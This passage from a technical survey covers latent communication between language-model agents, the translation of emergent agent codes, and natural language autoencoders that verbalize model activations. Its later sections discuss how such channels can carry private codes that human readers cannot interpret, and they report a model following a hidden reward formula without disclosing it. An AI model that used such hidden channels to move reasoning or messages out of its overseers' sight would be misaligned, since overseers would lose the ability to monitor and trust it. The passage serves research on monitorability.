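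These gains are evidence that the system is useful, but they can't show that it recovered the true thoughts. If the recovered thoughts are mixed invertibly and the adapter undoes the mixing, the prefix and every answer stay the same, as with relabelled symbols. Because ThoughtComm gives different thoughts to different agents, the adapter can do this only when the mixed thoughts belong to the same agents, as speed and cost do. This is exactly the mixing that Theorem 1 leaves open. Mixing shared and private thoughts might change accuracy, but it could raise or lower it, since the true thoughts don't necessarily make the best prefix.

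The gains could also come from the prefix itself. For instance, a trained prefix might make the model reason for longer before it answers. Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy changed by less than five percent when the prefix grew from one vector to 16, and improved with the number of latent variables before levelling off. Neither finding shows which variables the autoencoder recovered.

Agreement between agents is no better a test. In one experiment with the finetuning method, the agents agreed more often as the debate grew longer, while their accuracy stopped improving or fell.

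A more direct test would put known considerations into the agents' prompts. Researchers could tell agent 1 about heavy luggage in a random half of the cases, vary the time pressure separately, and check which recovered thoughts change. They could then link recovered thoughts to those two pieces of information in the prompt, but not necessarily to the agent's reasoning, because an agent may read about luggage and give it no weight.

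### Sending the hidden states themselves

Other systems send hidden states directly, without first searching for latent variables. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system in which one agent plans and another acts. As the planner writes its plan, Interlat collects the last-layer hidden state for each token. The actor receives these states through a small trained network, instead of the plan's text.

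An outsider who can see the planner's output can match each transmitted state to the word the planner chose from it, which is a considerable advantage in decoding the states. But Interlat can also compress its messages by having the planner feed its hidden states back into itself instead of writing words. As few as eight states then replace the whole plan, which cuts communication time by a factor of up to 24 and leaves the outsider with no words to match to the states.

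Interlat's training rewards the actor for responding differently to the correct message than to a message from another task. A second training term keeps the actor's behaviour close to what the written plan would produce. Du and colleagues tested Interlat in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The table gives success rates for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| What the actor received | Familiar kinds of task | New kinds of task |
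|---|---|---|
| Hidden states for the current task | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Hidden states from another task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| Random vectors with the same mean and covariance | 65.7% | 64.9% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Written plan, with an actor trained on such plans | 67.1% | 64.9% |

On familiar tasks, sending a message from the wrong task removed the whole benefit, so the actor was using the content. Part of this drop occurred because training rewarded it. On new tasks, random vectors did almost as well as real messages, with a difference of 0.5 percentage points, or two of 402 episodes (134 tasks, three runs each). Most of the small benefit on new tasks may therefore not come from the plan's content.

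### Does the receiver use the content?

In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) turned message swapping into a general audit. They list ThoughtComm and Interlat among systems that lack such a test, although Interlat's comparison with messages from other tasks is a version of one. They ran their own experiments on LatentMAS, which Zou, Yang and colleagues describe in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. Agents in LatentMAS reason in hidden states and pass on their KV caches.

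The audit compares accuracy with the right message, with a message about another problem from the same benchmark, and with no message. This splits the total effect into two parts:

$$U_{\text{right}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{right}} - U_{\text{other}}).$$

The last bracket is the value of content about the problem at hand. With Qwen3-4B on a set of hard mathematics problems, messages raised accuracy by 15 points, but messages about other problems already raised it by 8.3. With the larger Qwen3-8B, messages about other problems accounted for 8.1 of the 10 points gained. On GSM8K, the total effect for Qwen3-4B was only −1.0 points because receiving any message lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, while relevant content raised it by 5.2.

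The hard mathematics tests used only 60 and 40 problems, so the exact split is uncertain. For Qwen3-4B, the 95% confidence interval for the value of relevant content ran from 0.4 to 12.5 points. Zhang and Emu also compared the planner's message with one that the receiver generated itself using the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did no better with the planner's message than with its own, even though the planner's content was relevant, so useful content doesn't always require a second agent.

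*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* tested the matrix that LatentMAS uses to adapt one agent's states for the next. Replacing it with the identity matrix, which leaves the states unchanged, caused no significant loss of accuracy on any of three benchmarks. In mathematics and science, removing the transfer between agents altogether did not reduce accuracy. Transfer helped with writing code, but text messages helped much more.

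*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) uses agents that each refine a separate draft, so researchers can replace a message during a test without changing anything else the receiver sees.

### What the states contain

*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, analysed a system of four agents on mathematics, science and coding problems. Linear classifiers could identify the task almost perfectly from the hidden states, and the agent's role nearly as well. The states left most of the available dimensions unused, and different agents' states contained largely the same information.

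The states also indicated whether an answer would be correct, most clearly in the middle layers. But this signal was equally strong in an agent working alone, so collaboration hadn't created it.

These findings suggest that even a method that recovered the block of shared thoughts perfectly might mostly recover which question the agents had been asked. The task affects every agent's state, so it counts as a shared thought in Zheng and colleagues' model. An agent's role wouldn't count as a thought at all if it never changed, because $f$ would absorb it.

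In *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, Wu (2026) found similar redundancy in a channel between models that process images and text. A sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features used only 50 of them to describe the messages. It used nearly the same features on different benchmarks, with an average overlap of 0.906 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu cautions that some of this may reflect how the autoencoder was trained.

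A channel with few active features could still convey something that words can't. Wenzel (2026), in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, looked for such content. A probe distinguished concepts with 99.4% accuracy from sparse features of the sender's hidden states, but with only 80.4% accuracy from the text channel. When Wenzel turned the states into text and had a model read it back, 88% of the original features disappeared and different ones took their place.

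The missing features made no difference to task performance. On problems involving concepts in several languages, agents with the latent channel matched agents with text but never did better, and adding latent features to the text didn't help. Wenzel had expected an improvement and concluded that the missing features mostly or entirely encode surface form, such as wording, rather than meaning that the task requires. The tasks may have been too simple to need more, and Wenzel calls for harder ones involving complex concepts.

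Wenzel also aligned the states of Llama and Mistral using the Procrustes method, which finds the rotation that best maps one set of vectors onto another. For 92% of the states from one model, the closest state in the other was the correct match. An outsider who can already read one model's states could therefore often find their counterparts in another. But nonlinear methods aligned the models better, so a rotation does not capture the whole relationship.

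## Can a learned language be translated without parallel examples?

Translation systems usually learn from parallel examples, or sentences paired with their translations. Nobody has such pairs for a code that agents invented. But agents and people can play the same game or describe the same photographs, and this shared context can be used to link the agents' messages to human language.

Suppose the outsider in the sorting game sees every object the sender describes, and also has records of people describing similar objects in English. The sender uses k only for small red objects, and people call such objects "small and red". The outsider can match k to that phrase even though nobody has ever translated k. Swapping k and n is no longer a harmless relabelling, because each symbol would then go with the wrong objects.

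### Messages that produce the same belief

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) turned this idea into a method. It calls the vectors that agents exchange "neuralese", and it treats a vector and an English phrase as having the same meaning if they give a listener the same belief about the speaker's state.

Let $x_a$ be what the speaker observes, $x_b$ what the listener observes, and $z$ the message. A listener who knows how speakers choose their messages can apply Bayes' rule:

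$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\, p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x'_a} p(z \mid x'_a)\, p(x'_a, x_b)}.$$

The cost of translating $z$ as $z'$ is the average KL divergence between the two beliefs, taken over situations where both messages could occur:

$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z, X_b) \,\|\, \beta(z', X_b)\big) \;\Big|\; z, z' \Big].$$

The best translation of an agent's message is the phrase with the lowest loss. If k always means small and red, translating it as "red" gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, because "red" doesn't specify size. If another sender uses one symbol for all red objects, translating it as "small and red" gives an infinite loss, because the phrase excludes large red objects. A vague translation therefore has a lower loss than a falsely precise one.

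The sums run over every possible observation, so Andreas and colleagues estimate the cost by sampling:

1. Draw a situation from the game, along with some other observations that the speaker could have had, given what the listener sees.
2. Compute the listener's belief over these observations for the agent's message and for each candidate phrase.
3. Compute the divergence between the beliefs, and give it more weight if the speaker's observation makes both the message and the phrase likely.
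4. Average over many situations and choose the phrase with the lowest result.

One network, trained to imitate the agent, estimates how likely the agent is to send each message. Another, trained on records of human play, does the same for English. The method picks from a fixed list of phrases, such as the 50 most common two-word phrases in a set of bird descriptions, so it can't express a meaning that isn't on the list.

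The method also needs many messages in each language, each paired with what the speaker observed, so an outsider with only intercepted messages couldn't use it. It also can't be used to determine whether a message means "red" or "large" if the two always occur together.

### Preserving beliefs or preserving actions

The meaning of a message could instead be what it makes the listener do. Andreas and colleagues use an example with three shapes to show that the two definitions can conflict. One language has a name for each shape, while the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull one lever if the shape is large and another if it is small.

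Suppose that the shape with few sides is large, and that the two shapes with many sides are a large hexagon and a small shape. To preserve belief, a translator should render "hexagon" as "many", which leaves a one-half probability of the hexagon, whereas "few" rules it out. But a listener who hears "many" doesn't know which lever to pull, while one who hears "few" correctly pulls the lever for large shapes. The translator therefore has to describe the hexagon falsely to preserve action.

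Andreas and colleagues chose belief because they wanted people to understand the agents. They then asked how much reward this choice could cost. Their first proposition considers a game with one message and one action, rewards between 0 and 1, and a listener who takes the best action given their belief. If every translation has a cost of at most $D$, then

$$\text{reward with translation} \;\ge\; \text{reward with a shared language} - \sqrt{2D}.$$

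When $D$ is 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1. The bound gives no useful limit once $D$ reaches 0.5, so it doesn't apply usefully to the hexagon, where $D$ is 0.69.

The proof also has a gap. The cost $q$ gives little weight to situations where people rarely use the English phrase, but the listener still has to act in them. Suppose three states are equally likely, and the listener can already tell state 1 from the other two. The agent sends one message in states 1 and 2, and another in state 3. People use a single phrase in states 1 and 3, but use it in state 2 only once in a thousand times. If both messages are translated with this phrase, $q$ is at most 0.007 for each, so the loss should be below 0.12 according to the bound. But the listener mistakes state 2 for state 3 every time, and loses a third of the reward. The bound does hold if the average is taken over the situations in which the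 agent sends its message, however rarely people would use the phrase there.

The second proposition concerns people who play in different ways. For example, some drivers might report their position on the map and others their position relative to a junction. If the strategies share no phrases and only one has an exact match for each of the agent's messages, the method translates every message into that strategy's phrases, however few people use it. Conventional translation would choose the phrase that people use most often in the same states, which could be an uninformative one like "not sure".

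### Colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three games. In the first, the speaker had to indicate one of two colours, and in the second, one of two bird photographs. In the third, two drivers who couldn't see each other had to reach their destinations without colliding. The researchers recorded 382 driving games between paid workers, who could send messages of one to three words.

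The table shows how often a listener picked the speaker's true state from two options, so guessing would score 0.50. The human listener was simulated with a simple statistical model, whose choices matched real people's 83% of the time for colours and 77% for birds and driving. "Co-occurrence" is the conventional method.

| Speaker and listener | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent, no translation | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
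| Human to simulated human, no translation | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Agent to simulated human, by co-occurrence | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Agent to simulated human, by belief | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Human to agent, by co-occurrence | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Human to agent, by belief | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Matching beliefs worked better in every case. For colours, the simulated human did slightly better with the agent's translated messages (0.86) than with human ones (0.83). Andreas and colleagues attribute this to the agent having a better strategy. The driving results are much weaker. When an agent drove alongside a replayed human game and received the human's translated messages, the pair completed 67% of games with either method and 64% with random translations.

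These 2017 results used small networks and very short phrases. They show that in simple games, an outsider can translate without a dictionary if they have access to the shared world as both speakers see it.

### Translation by plausibility

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask whether translation is possible with much less information. Their translator has only a collection of texts in the unknown language and a way to judge which English texts are plausible. It has no access to what the speakers see. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues belong to Project CETI, which records sperm whales off the coast of Dominica.

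Translations can be judged by a prior $\rho$, a probability distribution over English texts that a language model could supply. Such models have learned facts about the world as well as grammar. For instance, GPT-3 gave a sentence about a calf nursing from its mother over 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence about its father. A prompt can adapt the prior to the speaker. After "A sperm whale said:", GPT-3 gave eating a giant squid a higher probability than eating a giant cheeseburger, though the reverse was true without the prompt.

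Let $f_\theta$ be a candidate translator and $x_1, \dots, x_m$ the texts to translate. Maximum likelihood chooses the translator whose output is most plausible overall:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{1}{\rho\big(f_\theta(x_i)\big)}.$$

The translator must give different texts different translations, since otherwise it could translate everything as "Hello". Goldwasser and colleagues define the translator's error as the fraction of texts it translates differently from a hypothetical ideal translator fluent in both languages.

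Their example is a puzzle in Welsh. The English reader knows four facts: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans). The three Welsh sentences are *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*.

*Bwytaodd* is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* appears twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind, so *siarc* means "shark". Sharks otherwise eat only salmon, so *eog* means "salmon". Salmon eat herring, so *bennog* means "herring". The Welsh word order must be verb, subject, object.

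The solution depends on the fact that sharks eat sharks and on the Welsh sentence about it. Without them, the two remaining Welsh sentences would describe a chain in which *siarc* eats *eog* and *eog* eats *bennog*. This could mean that sharks eat salmon and salmon eat herring, or that salmon eat herring and herring eat mysidacea. If the word order were also unknown, each chain could be read backwards, for a total of four translations. Repeating the two sentences would not rule out any of them.

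### The error that more data does not remove

Goldwasser and colleagues generalise the puzzle with random graphs. Each of the $n$ English words is a node, and an arrow from one word to another stands for a sentence such as "sharks eat salmon". An arrow links any ordered pair with probability $p$. The unknown language has $r$ words, each with a different English counterpart. For each ordered pair of these words, the presence or absence of an arrow is copied from the English graph with probability $\alpha$. Otherwise, an arrow is drawn at random with probability $p$. So $\alpha$ measures common ground, from 0 for unrelated facts to 1 for complete agreement.

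With at least 99% probability, the error of the most plausible translator satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \;\le\; O\!\left( \sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{\alpha^2 m}} \;+\; \frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d} \right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of sentences in the sample, and $O$ hides a constant factor. The number $d = pr$ is the average number of arrows leaving a word in the unknown language, a rough measure of its complexity. (The paper's informal statement describes $d$ as the average for the English graph, but its formal theorem uses $pr$.)

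The square root shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but $\log n/(\alpha^2 d)$ doesn't contain $m$. Replacing $\alpha$ with $\alpha/2$ gives

$$\frac{\log n}{(\alpha/2)^2 d} = 4 \cdot \frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d},$$

so halving the common ground quadruples this part of the bound. Take the constants from the formal theorem, with 100,000 words in each language and $p = 1/2$. With unlimited data, the bound is 5.9% for complete agreement, 23.6% for $\alpha = 1/2$ and 94% for $\alpha = 1/4$.

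The square comes from a contest between the true translator and its luckiest rival. A wrong translation of a sentence lands on an arbitrary pair of English words, which has no arrow with probability $1-p$. A correct translation has no arrow with probability $(1-\alpha)(1-p)$. If a rival mistranslates $A$ sentences, the truth should therefore lead by about $\alpha(1-p)A$ sentences. But there are up to $n^r$ rivals, and chance can help the luckiest by roughly $\sqrt{A\, r\log n}$. The truth is safe only when

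$$A > \frac{r\log n}{\alpha^2(1-p)^2}.$$

The unknown language has only about $pr^2$ different sentences. Dividing by this number gives $\log n/(\alpha^2 pr)$, apart from the factor $(1-p)^2$. A larger sample reveals more of these sentences but doesn't change how many the language has.

Symmetry is the clearest case in which the true translator cannot be identified without parallel examples. Suppose that three animals eat one another in a ring, A eating B, B eating C and C eating A, and that nothing else distinguishes them. Rotating the three names turns every true sentence into another true sentence, so three translators fit equally well. They are observationally equivalent, like the 24 codes in the sorting game, and the remaining error is an identifiability limit. When $\alpha$ is below 1, a wrong translator can fit better than the true one, because some correct translations look false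 in English.

With complete agreement, the real error would usually be far smaller than this upper bound, because large random graphs with many arrows almost never have an exact symmetry. But real languages may have systematic symmetries that random graphs lack. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of swapping "left" and "right", which leaves most texts plausible. They call a translator a $\gamma$-plausible ambiguity if at most a fraction $\gamma$ of its translations are impossible under the prior. As the sample grows, the guaranteed error falls only to the worst error among translators whose translations are all possible under the prior. Goldwasser and colleagues note that some of these ambiguities can be resolved only with supervision, which means an anchor.

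### Languages without visible structure

A second model makes no assumption about how sentences are built. It assumes only that some texts are nonsense in both languages, such as a claim to have died three times tomorrow. If $\alpha$ is now the fraction of texts that are nonsense, at most one half, then with 99% probability

$$\mathrm{err} \;\le\; O\!\left( \frac{\log |\Theta|}{\alpha \min(m, |T|)} \right).$$

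$|\Theta|$ is the number of candidate translators, and $|T|$ is the number of texts in the unknown language before the nonsense is removed. The probability that a wrong translator turns an observed text into nonsense, and is thereby exposed, is about $\alpha$ times its error rate. The logarithm appears because the data have to eliminate every wrong candidate.

Halving $\alpha$ only doubles this bound, but more data again stops helping, this time once $m$ is well above $|T|$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families of translators, no algorithm can beat the bound by more than a constant factor, because the families contain many independent ambiguities that the texts usually leave unresolved.

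Both bounds are more favourable when the language is complex and the translator is simple. A translator that works word by word has far fewer possible forms than one that could assign any English text to any message. This gives some hope of translating whale communication if it is rich enough, though the theorems do not account for the computing time needed to search through the candidate translators.

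The experiments used synthetic languages. For the graph model, Goldwasser and colleagues generated ten English words with $p = 1/2$ and tried every possible translator. The best one made fewer errors when the languages agreed more and when the unknown language had more words. These tests support the trends the theorem predicts but not the numerical value of its bound. With nine words in the unknown language and complete agreement, the bound is above 170, while an error rate can't exceed 1.

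The test of the nonsense model used 100,000 source sentences, a million English sentences and 100,000 candidate translators. Errors fell faster when more texts were nonsense. But the candidates were random, so any two of them disagreed on almost every sentence. If half of all texts are nonsense, each new sentence eliminates about half of the wrong candidates, so about 17 sentences leave about one wrong candidate. The test included no candidates that differed from the correct translator only by swapping "left" and "right", which would have been much harder to eliminate.

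### When one pair is enough

Many translation systems for images and text work by matching distributions. They look for a map that makes the translated examples, as a collection, resemble examples from the target. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) shows why this fails and how little outside information can be enough to fix it.

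Matching distributions alone fails here in the same way as it does for rotated Gaussians. If a quantity follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$, replacing $x$ with $2\mu - x$ leaves the curve unchanged. A system that flips every value around the mean before translating it therefore matches the target distribution as well as the correct system does. In a test with handwritten digits, where the correct translation was the same digit rotated, methods that only matched distributions turned a 7 into other digits.

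*Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) describes one remedy, matching two or more groups separately by using labels that identify each example's group. A false map can then fit the data only if it preserves every group's distribution at once.

Shrestha and colleagues instead assume that the true map is smooth and invertible. They also assume structural sparsity and a technical condition, both from a 2022 theorem by Zheng and colleagues. The sparsest map can then differ from the true one only by reordering the variables and transforming each one separately. Matching the distributions leaves two options for each transformation, one increasing and one decreasing. For colour and size, that makes at most $2! \times 2^2 = 8$ candidates, and one randomly chosen pair of matching examples rules out all the wrong ones with probability 1.

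This takes fewer anchors than an unknown matrix or an unstructured code because the outsider already has samples of the true variables and only has to find the correspondence. The theorem covers continuous variables, so it doesn't apply to strings of symbols. Shrestha and colleagues found that up to ten pairs were usually enough for sensible results on 128-by-128-pixel images.

### From invented codes to English

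In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried to translate the codes of trained agents without any parallel data. They call this the first such attempt because they count the method of Andreas and colleagues as using parallel data. That classification is disputed, since it depends on whether messages and phrases from the same game states count as "parallel".

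Levy and colleagues compared four games in which a sender saw a photograph and sent six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and a receiver tried to find the photograph among ten. The games differed in the nine wrong options. In one game, these could be any photographs. In the other three, they came from different categories, from the same broad group as the target (a cow when the target was a giraffe) or from the same category as the target (another giraffe).

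To build the translation system, the researchers took a language model trained on English and trained it further on the agents' messages and on English captions. It learned partly by repairing scrambled text and partly by back-translation, which means translating a text into the other language and then trying to recover the original from the translation. The captions were not paired with the messages, but they described photographs from the collection used in the games, so the two languages had a great deal of what Goldwasser and colleagues call common ground.

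The table gives the results. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human caption, on a scale from 0 to 100. Levy and colleagues compared each translation with the photograph's five captions and used the best score. The CLIP score uses a neural network to measure how well a text matches an image.

| Language translated | Receiver's accuracy | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
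| Code from the game with any photographs | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Code from the game with different categories | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Code from the game with the same broad group | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Code from the game with the same category | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Messages from untrained agents | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |
| Chinese captions | – | 5.65 | – |

Harder games did not consistently produce more translatable codes, contrary to what Levy and colleagues had expected. The game with the same broad group produced the most varied messages and the lowest BLEU score. In the hardest game, the agents used a smaller range of symbols, and their code was easier to translate.

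The scores show that the system recovered some information from the messages. In a separate analysis of photographs with a single labelled concept, guessing the most common concept for each message gave an F1 score of 0.643 over 12 categories (1 would be perfect). But even the best CLIP score is only about 29% of the way from the untrained agents' score (0.151) to that of human captions (0.29).

Outscoring untrained agents is also not enough to show that the translations are correct. Captions share many stock phrases, such as "a man riding a", so a fluent caption of the wrong photograph can earn some credit. Scoring each translation against the captions of a different photograph would measure how much credit comes from this overlap.

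### Fluent but wrong

In the Chinese test, the system translated a caption about two zebras strolling on a grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." The English is fluent and the scene is plausible, but the animals are wrong. When translating one of the agents' codes, the system described a photograph of a laptop and a second monitor as a laptop "and a mouse". In another example, it described a woman with a tennis racket as a man. Levy and colleagues chose their appendix examples from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores, so typical translations are probably worse.

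Some of these details can't have come from the messages. In the game with different categories, the messages had an entropy of about 7.7 bits, equivalent to about 210 equally common messages, which is too few to specify a full caption with people, clothes, objects and places. The system had learned to write captions of a certain length, so it filled in the rest with details that captions usually contain. A reader of the English can't tell which words came from the message.

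Levy and colleagues also compared codes from different training runs and found almost no correlation in how well the system translated them for the same photographs. This is consistent with separately trained agents failing to understand one another, though randomness in training the translation system could also help explain the low correlation.

One proposed test of faithfulness is to translate a message into English and back, then check whether the receiver still finds the photograph. This would reveal lost information but not a consistent error. If the system translated every zebra message as "elephant" and every "elephant" back into the zebra message, the receiver would do as well as before. A better test would be to give a person the English and ask them to find the photograph, which is essentially how Andreas and colleagues evaluated belief.

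Researchers may have no photographs to check whale translations against. In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) propose judging a translator by its English output alone. The translator works on one segment at a time, and the test measures how often the translated segments make more sense in their original order than in a shuffled one. A translator that invents fluent but unrelated sentences should fail, because those sentences won't form a coherent sequence. In trials on human languages with little data and on constructed languages, the test's scores correlated closely with standard scores based on reference translations.

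The shuffling test gives evidence that a translator isn't making up its output, but it can't detect every systematic error. A translator that always swaps "left" and "right" produces a story as coherent as the true one, and shuffling damages both equally. Goldwasser and colleagues had already raised the extreme case, in which two beings talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

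## Do plain-language readings of activations say what the activations contain?

Translating a message into English and back can hide a consistent error, and so can a recent method for reading a language model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turn an activation into a short English text and then turn the text back into an activation. Anthropic has used these natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to test its Claude models before release.

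### A round trip through English

An NLA consists of two networks made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer $V$ receives an activation $h$ in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a text $z$. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the text and estimates the activation. Training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(\cdot \mid h).$$

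The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for texts that lead to small errors. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

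Unmodified copies of a model write nonsense because they were never trained on input with an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training on activations paired with summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each summary from the text that preceded the activation. It was prompted to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The summaries are thus another model's guesses, made without access to the activations. The FVE was 0.3 to 0.4 after supervised training, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

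*Cycle-consistent activation oracles* arrived at the same idea independently, as a way around the lack of activations paired with true descriptions.

### Why reconstruction does not fix the meaning

The verbalizer and the reconstructor are a sender and a receiver, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies them as a case of emergent communication. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "red" and "blue" in every text and the reconstructor undid the swap. The error would stay the same, as with a relabelling in the sorting game, but the text would get these colours wrong. Any other reversible rule for rewriting texts would also leave the error unchanged, so the training objective can't determine what the words mean. The problem also appeared in practice, when some runs in early experiments without the supervised start degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept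 rising.

The supervised start and a penalty for drifting away from it tie the words to their ordinary meanings. The penalty is the KL divergence between the verbalizer's current distribution over words and its distribution at the start. If the starting verbalizer would have written a word with probability $q$ and the trained one always writes it, the penalty for that word is $\ln(1/q)$. For example, if the starting verbalizer gave "red" a high probability as an object's color and "blue" a probability of 0.001, always writing "blue" incurs a penalty of 6.9. But if it gave "forest" and "market" equal probabilities of 0.5, always writing "market" incurs a penalty of only 0.69, and the pair could use that choice to signal something unrelated to places. So the penalty protects meaning less where the starting verbalizer was guessing than where it could already read the activation.

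Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting the texts before reconstruction. Paraphrasing the texts, reordering their points and translating them into French all lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow during training. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact phrasing or word order. It is weaker evidence against a consistent swap of meanings, because a paraphrase of "market" still refers to a market and so would preserve the swap.

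### Editing the text and steering the model

A better test of the words is to change them and see what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the text, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference to steer the model:

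$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z).$$

Steering worked about half the time. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" no longer appeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", though some completions made little sense.

The result limits what the words can mean, because a person chose the edit using ordinary English. If "mouse" were a private code for "tractor", the edit would have steered the model towards tractors. But the experiment tests the reconstructor more than the verbalizer, because adding a mouse direction and subtracting a rabbit direction could change the rhyme even if the original activation contained no plan to write "rabbit".

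The edit might also have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a reward formula in the system prompt that favoured even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered with the difference, which produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. The edit contained no number, so it must have affected something earlier than the choice of number. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate through Claude's public interface.

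### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

NLA texts often contain false statements about what the model has just read. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check such claims. In these checks, claims about a passage's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and even the false claims were usually related to the passage.

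The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim from a text worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so reconstruction quality is a poor test of any single claim. Claims that recur at neighbouring words are more often true, so the researchers trust them more. But recurrence can't rule out errors the verbalizer makes consistently, because neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text.

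Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. A publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Dingeto then replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and checked whether the score dropped. Only about 2% of the 1,517 replacements lowered the score, with the figure ranging from 1.6% to 4.2% depending on how large a drop counted.

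Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the score responds weakly even to content that is certainly there. In one control, a topic was known to be in the activation, and the method detected it only 28% of the time. Linear probes give a more robust comparison. After correction for chance, they recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general topic about 18% of the time. Most of the details therefore seem to be missing from the activation, or at least not linearly readable there, and the verbalizer substitutes plausible ones.

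Paraphrasing the text lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.75, while hiding the content words lowered it to 0.04, so the score mostly reflects the text's gist.

A high FVE on varied text can hide the same weakness. Suppose activations have a variance of 1 across a large corpus and the average squared error is 0.3, so the FVE is 0.7. If the activations for a set of similar problems have a variance of only 0.1, the same error gives an FVE of −2, which is much worse than guessing their average. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought* found this pattern in three open-weight NLAs. When only the price in a mathematics problem varied, all three reconstructed the activations less accurately than guessing the average would have. The Gemma NLA still detected some of the differences, but the Qwen NLA apparently detected none.

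### Private codes

Dingeto tested whether a verbalizer can mislead even when the information is present, using a setting in which every fact is known. A small language model read stories made from a template, and an NLA described the model's activation partway through each story. Each story gave a name, a place and an object before that point, and an activity and an ending after it. The table shows one text, which scored 0.94.

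| Detail | In the story | In the NLA's text | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

Three false claims affected the score, while the only true one hardly did. The clearest case is the activity, which the activation couldn't have contained because the model hadn't yet reached it. The reconstructor still relied on the word "paint", so the word must have carried some other information.

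Dingeto calls such wording a private code and found it in all five runs with standard training. To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's texts. Between 53% and 89% of the claims in coded positions affected the reconstruction with the original reconstructor, compared with 8% to 23% with the new one. True claims kept their influence, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse. This is the same method as cross-play between agents, and it can detect swapped meanings that a paraphrase would preserve.

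The experiment shows that the standard kind of training can produce private codes even when no one rewards secrecy. It used toy models and fixed templates, so it doesn't show that the NLAs for Claude or Qwen use such codes. Dingeto attributes the false details in the Qwen texts mainly to missing information.

### Training the model to stay readable

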